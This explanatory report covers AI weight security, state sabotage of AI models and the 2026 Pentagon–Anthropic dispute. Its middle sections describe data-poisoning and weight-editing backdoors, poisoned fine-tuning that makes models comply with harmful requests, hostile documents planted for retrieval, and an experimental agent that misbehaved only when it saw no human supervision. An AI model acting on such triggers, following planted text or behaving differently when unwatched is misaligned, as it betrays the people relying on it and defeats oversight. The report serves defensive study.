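Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, while others thought SL3 was enough against anyone. Because they disagreed so widely, a claim that a particular set of measures amounts to SL5 deserves little trust.

Even if the pessimists are right about SL5, they may be wrong that security beyond SL3 is pointless. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the largest kind. A state would have to use one of its largest operations against a company that had actually reached SL4, and many states cannot run operations of that size.

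Delaying a theft also helps when models become outdated quickly. If a theft takes two years, the stolen model may by then be no better than one anybody can download.

The objection that strict security would hamper the companies' work is more serious, and people who favour strong security largely accept it. Thiergart said the strict compartments typical of secret American programmes would reduce productivity too much to be practical. She also said that government clearances take too long, that many of the companies' best engineers are not US citizens, and that few of them would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

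As a rough calculation, suppose strict security slowed a company's research by 10%, so that after a year it was about 1.2 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Suppose also that stealing the weights would let a rival close a five-month gap, which is about how far the NCSC thinks open models trail the best private ones at hacking. Counting only the effect on the company's lead, the security would be worth having if it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 24 percentage points (1.2 divided by 5). If it slowed research by 30%, it would have to cut the chance by more than 72 points, which is possible only if theft is otherwise very likely.

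Nobody has published a good measurement of either number. The calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model. That harm matters more to a government than to the company, which is a reason for governments to pay part of the cost.

To deal with the cost, the task force proposes that companies put up the buildings and order the chips early. They would impose the strictest rules only when a model was dangerous enough to need them, within six months of deciding to. This seems sensible for anything that takes years to build, but a patient state would try to get in before the rules took effect. According to RAND, most intrusions by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a company that sealed its network in 2028 could already have a spy on its staff.

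## How could a foreign state sabotage an AI system, and would anyone notice?

A spy on an AI company's staff could change a model instead of copying it, and leave the altered version in place for the company to rely on. Some kinds of sabotage don't need a spy, because an outsider can influence a model by putting data where its developer will collect it.

Suppose a defence ministry trains a model to detect intrusions by scoring how suspicious each connection on its network looks. A foreign intelligence service wants the detector to ignore only the service's own hackers, because if it missed everyone, the ministry would soon notice ordinary criminals getting in.

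### Poisoned training data

The detector learns from past traffic labelled harmless or malicious. The foreign service picks a marker, a rare pattern that its hackers can add to their traffic, and gets it into examples labelled harmless. Training adjusts the detector's weights to predict the labels. Because the marker predicts "harmless" perfectly in the training examples, the detector learns to rely on it. When the hackers later add the marker to an attack, the detector gives the attack a low threat score. The ministry's tests don't contain the marker, so the detector passes them.

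*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that poisoned training data can have entirely correct labels. TrojAI was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Its testers trained small models to separate harmless traffic, such as Gmail and Skype, from the messages criminals use to control hacked computers. They poisoned some of the models by adding a pattern to part of the harmless traffic. That traffic was still harmless and correctly labelled, so checking the labels would not have revealed the poisoning.

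A state has several ways to get such examples into the training data. If the ministry trains on its own traffic, hackers who already control one unimportant machine could send harmless messages with the marker for months. If it uses public data, they could tamper with the source. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change the content that later developers download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

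### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning the text that language models train on assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The team came mainly from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They gave bigger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and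 ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The team wanted the model to learn to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, roughly as the number of equally likely tokens to choose from at each step. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

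The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Nobody has published a test at the scale of DeepSeek's V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but if 250 documents were enough there too, about one token in 35 million would be poisoned.

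Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. In a second experiment, however, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

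The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, so a state would probably have to infiltrate a supplier, which is harder than publishing web pages.

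### Would it work for subtler sabotage?

It is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, and Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors in their main experiment would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that frontier models are much larger than any model in the study, and that producing gibberish is very different from secretly sending out data.

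This difference matters to the ministry if it uses a language model to investigate alarms. To protect the foreign hackers, that model would have to recognise their marker in a log, dismiss the alarm and write a believable explanation. This is probably much harder to teach with 250 documents. A simple detector that only produces a score is easier to corrupt, because it only needs to learn that the marker means "harmless".

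Experiments suggest that post-training removes some of the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that used comments in public online discussions to try to make models prefer one of two named things. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million weights preferred the promoted option 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Training on sample instructions and answers reduced this gap from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, leaving about 40% of the effect. Less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

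If that trend continued, frontier models would keep very little of the poison. But in earlier work on "sleeper agents", researchers trained models to misbehave after a trigger and found that these backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. They had added the backdoors through later training instead of hiding them in web text, which may explain the difference. It's unclear whether larger models are more or less vulnerable.

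The number 250 may also depend on when the poisoned data appears in training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that models' sensitivity to poison changed during training and also depended on model size.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closest to the ministry's problem because it deals with models that act as agents. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked on only 0.2% of prompts right after the first stage of training, but on 20% by the end of post-training. A developer who tested the model after the first stage would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

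The 20% figure also overstates the attacker's chances, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. A hacker who got past the ministry's agent once in 32 tries would set off 31 alarms. And 0.1% of a training set of 15 billion tokens is 15 million tokens, about 36 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. A state could publish that much, but developers would have more chances to notice it and filter it out.

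### Insiders and downloaded parts

An insider, such as an engineer on the detector project, could relabel examples, alter the training program or replace the finished model without going through the public web. Reese and colleagues mention a reported case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. The case did not involve a foreign state, but it suggests that even a junior employee can have enough access to sabotage a model.

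The ministry may also install a backdoor by accident. Few organisations train large models from scratch, so its contractor might download one from a public repository and fine-tune it on network traffic. An attacker could take a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a nearly identical name. Researchers have shown that this is feasible. Backdoors in image models have survived when the models were adapted to new tasks, so fine-tuning might not remove this one.

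Public repositories have also contained model files that ran malicious code on the user's computer. Security software has a fair chance of catching this because it is ordinary malware, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code to find.

### Altered weights

An attacker who can write to the server that holds the detector doesn't need to touch the training data to plant a backdoor. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, researchers edited selected weights in two older language models using just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The backdoor often worked nearly every time, and the models' normal performance hardly changed.

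Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a large model, but they don't help against sabotage, because the attacker only has to send in a small change. Shared computing platforms are one possible way in. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and at the German software company SAP that let them reach other customers' private AI files.

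Changes made after testing are fairly easy to detect. The ministry can compute a cryptographic hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and check the file against it each time the detector starts. It has to keep the original hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. It could also reload the approved version often. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, rebuilds its computing environments regularly, so an insider's changes should disappear at the next rebuild. Neither measure would find a backdoor that was already there when the ministry approved the model.

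### Hostile instructions in what the system reads

An attacker can also manipulate a model's decisions without altering the model. A language model that investigates the ministry's alarms probably consults documents such as old incident reports or a list of approved suppliers. A hacker who can add a document to that collection could claim in it that his server belongs to a data-backup company. When the model looks up the server, it finds the document and closes the alarm.

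Sabotaging an AI system can take very little text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time by planting five documents for each question. Some agents keep notes on earlier cases, and a false note about a hacker's server could mislead such an agent for months after the planted document is gone.

The ministry has a better chance of investigating this than it would with a backdoor, because the hostile text is readable and may still be in the records. It can also limit who may add documents. For serious alarms, it could require the agent to check a claim against a source that an intruder can't edit, or to pass the case to a person.

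### Attacks on data centres and power

A state that doesn't mind being noticed can switch the detector off by attacking the data centre or its electricity supply. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An outage would be most useful to the state if timed to coincide with an intrusion. The ministry could prepare by keeping a simple signature-based detector on its own premises. This would also give some protection against a hidden backdoor, since the marker would have no effect on that detector.

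An outage does less damage to a model that is still in training. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so in a power cut they might lose a few hours of work plus the time to restart. Destroying the chips would be much worse, because replacing thousands of them could take months.

### How well can people find backdoors?

Ordinary testing won't find a well-chosen marker. A marker made of eight random bytes, for example, has about 18 quintillion possible values. TrojAI therefore looked for ways to examine the model itself. From 2020 its testers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote programs to detect which models had them. NIST ran the programs on models the teams had never seen.

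The two methods that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. In weight analysis, a program calculates statistics about a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and tampered models. This is fast but gets less reliable as models grow, because a small change is harder to detect among billions of weights. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour, so for the ministry's detector it would search for a small change that makes known attacks look harmless. This takes much more computing, but it did better on the larger models and can produce the trigger as evidence.

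Reese and colleagues mostly report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

The AUC figures in the table are for one team's weight-analysis method. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from AUC by assuming that the scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width.

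| Type of model tested | AUC | Tampered models caught if 10% of clean ones are wrongly flagged | Caught if 1% are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malware-detection round | 0.99 | 98% | 83% |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 85% | 50% |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 37% | 8% |
| Third malware-detection round | 0.72 | 32% | 7% |

The third malware round was probably the one with the criminals' control traffic, judging by the order of the contests. If so, this method did worst on the models most like the ministry's detector. Another team's program did better than this method on object detection, reaching 0.93, and some team's program may have done better on the third malware round too.

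Backdoor detection has the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection, even at an AUC of 0.99. If 10 models in 10,000 had backdoors, and a detector caught 83% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 1 in 13 of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

Tampering is also harder to detect in real conditions than in the contest. The teams usually had sample models, both clean and tampered, that the testers had made in the same way as the hidden ones. The ministry has one detector and no tampered version to compare it with.

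The results for language models were mixed. In a 2024 round, the four best programs scored a perfect AUC of 1, but the test had only 12 models, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. A spy might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and when researchers tried the same programs on models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors made little difference, and the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05.

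The largest models in the programme had 9 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be an idea or a situation instead of a phrase. They describe one experimental agent that looked for signs of human supervision and misbehaved only when it found none, so a test that the agent recognised as a test would miss the misbehaviour.

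A model that nobody has tampered with can also develop something like a backdoor. If most of the cows in an image model's training photos are standing on grass, the model may learn to identify cows by the grass. If the ministry discovered that its detector ignored traffic with an odd pattern, the cause might be a foreign spy or a harmless office program that happened to produce that pattern during training. An attacker could exploit the weakness either way, but the ministry would struggle to prove that anyone had planted it.

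### Repairing a tampered model

If the ministry finds a backdoor, it may want to save the model instead of paying for a new one. TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × M₁ / M₀

A₀ and A₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after the repair, and M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on an ordinary test of ability before and after it. If a repair cut the backdoor's success from 100% to 40% and the test score fell from 60 to 57, fidelity would be 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57, compared with 1 for a perfect repair.

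In late 2024, the best entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues say that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. For something as important as an intrusion detector, the ministry would probably be safer training a new model on data it trusts, if it can work out which data that is.

### What the agencies advise

In May 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center issued guidance on data security jointly with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Britain and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and data drift, the gradual change that makes old training data less representative of current conditions.

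Drift usually has an innocent cause. If the ministry changes its video-call software, the detector may raise false alarms about the new traffic until someone retrains it. But drift also makes sabotage harder to notice, because staff who see the detector getting worse will probably blame drift. When they retrain it on recent traffic, they may include the saboteur's examples too.

The guidance sets out ten steps, starting with using reliable sources and checking that data stays intact, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. It recommends keeping a record of where data came from and using digital signatures, which let the ministry check that nobody has changed a dataset since a trusted person approved it. Signatures would stop the trick with expired domains if the ministry compared each download with the approved version, but they would not help if the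 data was already poisoned when it was signed.

Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reported that the NSA has since joined in issuing broader guidance on the AI supply chain, which covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. This is closer to what the ministry needs, since clean data is little use if its contractor starts with a tampered model.

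### Has a state done it?

No government seems to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state planted a backdoor in an AI model or poisoned a model in use. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen outside research. They had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories without finding a coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the methods miss some backdoors and a state would probably be more interested in private models.

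Other attempts to mislead AI have been cruder. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. The nearest thing to a state campaign may be the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites with few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests, though other researchers found a much lower rate. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim it has just found in a web search, even if nobody has poisoned its training.

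### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state that is racing to build AI far more powerful than anyone else's. The state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. They expect the rivals, who are in danger either way, to disable the project before it gets that far. Every state can foresee this, so none has much to gain from racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare this with the nuclear standoff, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy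 it in return.

Rival states would probably start with less destructive forms of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It also says that mutual deterrence through sabotage would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and was able to sabotage it.

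It is doubtful that a rival state would know when to sabotage an AI project, or that the sabotage would do lasting damage. A missile launch is easy to see, but a breakthrough in training might be known to a few dozen people in one building. Even a rival that knew about the project would have no test for when it had become too dangerous. If the rival did launch a cyberattack, a company with good backups might recover in a few weeks.

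The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, so a state can avoid punishment by not attacking. Under MAIM, a state would strike first to stop a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and it might misjudge how advanced the project was.

Secrecy also weakens poisoning as a deterrent, because a threat deters only people who know about it and poisoning works best when the victim doesn't notice. If a training run failed for no obvious reason, its owners might mistake sabotage for a programming error and carry on, or blame a foreign state for their own error and retaliate. TrojAI had trouble telling planted backdoors from accidental ones, which suggests that the cause would be hard to establish quickly in a crisis.

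*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for deterrence over an AI race, warns that better security and surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible. If AI projects could also withstand cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Governments that help their AI companies keep spies out could therefore leave their rivals with fewer ways to stop a project short of war.

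## What happens when a government depends on an AI company it does not control?

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally declared the American AI company Anthropic a danger to the department's systems. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model Claude during a war if the company disliked how the military was using it. Three months later the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and allied governments learned that their access depends on the US government as well as on the company.

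### Two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the military's terms already permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

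For a long time this didn't seem to bother anyone. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

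Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

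If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who would decide than about what the military would do. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. A day earlier, Anthropic had said it had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the department. But allowing "all lawful uses" would in practice leave government lawyers to judge what is lawful, at least until someone could bring a case to court.

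### From a deadline to a designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

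Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what this meant for them. According to Lawfare, government lawyers later treated that wider ban as no longer part of the case.

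A supply-chain risk designation is a Defense Department finding that a supplier endangers the department's systems, and it restricts use of that supplier. The department designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252, which Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about foreign-made technology, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 also lets the department exclude risky suppliers, and the legal blog Notice & Comment describes it as rarely used. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

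The department's reasons under section 3252 came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic gave it new data, and could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The rest of the memo was about the company's conduct, including its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

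Some of Michael's complaints looked weaker once the court had the details. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. That would be a serious burden for an officer under attack, but it would not give Anthropic a say in ordinary operations. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had since told the department that the company had no objection.

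On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The answer depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

| What a supplier might do | Model on the supplier's servers | Model on a closed government network |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the customer | Close the account at once | Withhold the next version; the delivered one keeps running |
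| Change the weights | Swap the model at any time, possibly unnoticed | Deliver a new model, which the customer can test first |
| Filter requests or add hidden instructions | Do so for every request | Put them in the delivered software, which the customer can inspect |
| Read the customer's questions | Usually possible | Only if the customer sends them |
| Plant hidden behaviour | Train it into the model | Train it into the model before delivery |

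Anthropic's control over its own servers let it give Fable 5 safeguards that could at first weaken answers to users suspected of training other models on them, without telling those users. A ministry that sorted its intrusion alarms with a model run on the supplier's servers would have to trust the supplier for as long as it used the model.

With Claude Gov, however, Anthropic gives the model to the department or a contractor and afterwards cannot access, change or shut it down, or see what users ask. One safeguard rates how risky each request looks, but Anthropic can't see the ratings and the safeguard can't block anything. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government offered no evidence against this account and dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery.

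Michael's warning about new data was also mistaken. A delivered model's weights stay fixed, so it does not learn from new material unless somebody retrains it. It may become less useful as the world changes, but Anthropic can't cause that remotely.

The same isolation prevents Anthropic from checking whether the military obeys the two restrictions. These are promises in a contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

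The department's remaining argument is that Anthropic could build something into the model before handing it over. Training can make a model refuse tasks. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

Refusals like these are easy to find. The department and its cloud providers test each version before using it. If a model refused a share p of the military's requests, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in n independent, realistic tests would be

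1 − (1 − p)^n

For a model that refused 1% of requests, 300 tests would reveal the problem about 95% of the time.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Anthropic calls its delivered models static, which is true of the weights, but the same weights can respond differently when a prompt contains a later date or names a particular country. Any such detail could trigger a backdoor, and IARPA's TrojAI programme found no reliable way to rule one out, even in smaller models.

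Every closed model has that problem, however. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. The public quarrel suggests that Anthropic's wishes differ from the military's, but it is poor evidence of secret sabotage, since a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. A more realistic danger is that a later version of Claude might be more reluctant to help with weapons, either by Anthropic's intention or as a side effect of safety training. The department could test the new version and keep using the old one until it was satisfied.

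### Two courts, two answers

Lin, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, suspended the section 3252 designation and the two public orders on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the court found no record of which alternatives he had considered. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

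The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under FASCSA and in April declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

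On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent the department from doing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report.

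The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since FASCSA does not require a bad motive. This explains much of the difference between the rulings, but the courts also seem to have viewed the facts differently. Lin saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the majority found "ample support" for the department's fears. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. That argument is weak if the department tests every new version before use, although a military that wants the latest model has to keep accepting versions it can't fully inspect.

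The larger difficulty with the ruling is that it could cover many companies, since most commercial models are trained to refuse some requests. In asking the full court to rehear the case, Anthropic argued that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The department has a good reason not to buy a product that won't do the job, but it needs a stronger reason to stop its contractors from using that product too.

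Both rulings currently stand. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably grant it. That forecast is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

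That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go well beyond the two restrictions Lin described, so Michael may have been referring to Anthropic's general terms. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", though the NSA, which is part of the same department, had reportedly begun using Mythos in April, after the designation.

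### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily tell users apart by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

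The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Public knowledge of the government's reason therefore comes mainly from Anthropic. In the company's account, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

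A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could use the same trick and a foreign spy could use an American's account. It's also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5 if the problem was in Fable 5's safeguards. The legal basis was also new. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, but this order required American approval for foreigners just to use a model.

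The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly backed the order the next day. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, she wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a dig at Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Her post suggests that the February quarrel had not ended, but it isn't evidence that the quarrel caused the order.

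The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, so they lasted 18 days. An allied agency using Fable 5 to search old code could have waited that long, but an agency using it to sort live intrusion alarms could not. Checking 100,000 alerts a day by hand would have taken roughly a thousand analysts. The agency would probably have switched to an older model instead, if it had already tested one for the job.

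The order also affected the people who test these models. An order that covered all foreign nationals would have covered the British staff at Britain's AISI. AISI's testing of the restricted models reportedly did not resume until October. The order had ended three months earlier, so it can't fully explain the delay, and the other causes are unclear. AISI has no legal right to test American models, so it could do little but wait.

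### What could reduce the dependence?

A government could use several suppliers, hold its own copy of a closed model, run an open-weight model or build a model itself. These remedies protect against different risks.

| Remedy | If the supplier withdraws | If Washington bars foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Works after a switch | Fails if they are all American |
| Government-held copy | Works, but the copy ages | Could still run, though perhaps not legally |
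| Open-weight model | Works | Works if the agency already has the file |
| Nationally built model | Works | Works, unless the order also stops sales of chips |

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic there were many, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. Even so, the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it reportedly used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. An agency that wants to be able to switch quickly has to pay for contracts it may hardly use and test every model with its own tools in advance. Using more suppliers also weakens security, because more companies handle the agency's data and a spy has more employees to recruit and more networks to attack.

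Suppliers may also fail together. If two suppliers each had a 5% chance of being unavailable in a given month, both would be unavailable in only 0.25% of months, provided their failures were independent. But one order from the Commerce Department could cut an ally off from every American supplier at once. Rival companies could also adopt similar restrictions, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity.

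A government-held copy of the model would protect an agency from a sudden cut-off, as Claude Gov's set-up largely does already. Running it need not cost much by government standards. A billion tokens a day would cost about $1.8 million a year at the rate RAND cites for GPT-4, half a cent per thousand tokens. A newer model may cost more to run, and the secure building and its staff would probably cost far more than the computing. The copy would also become outdated. If the NCSC is right about how far open models lag, a free download might be just as good at hacking within about half a year.

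Every extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from. If every Five Eyes member held a copy, the weights would be only as safe as the weakest member's security. For that reason alone, a company might refuse to hand over its best model, or the US government might block the transfer.

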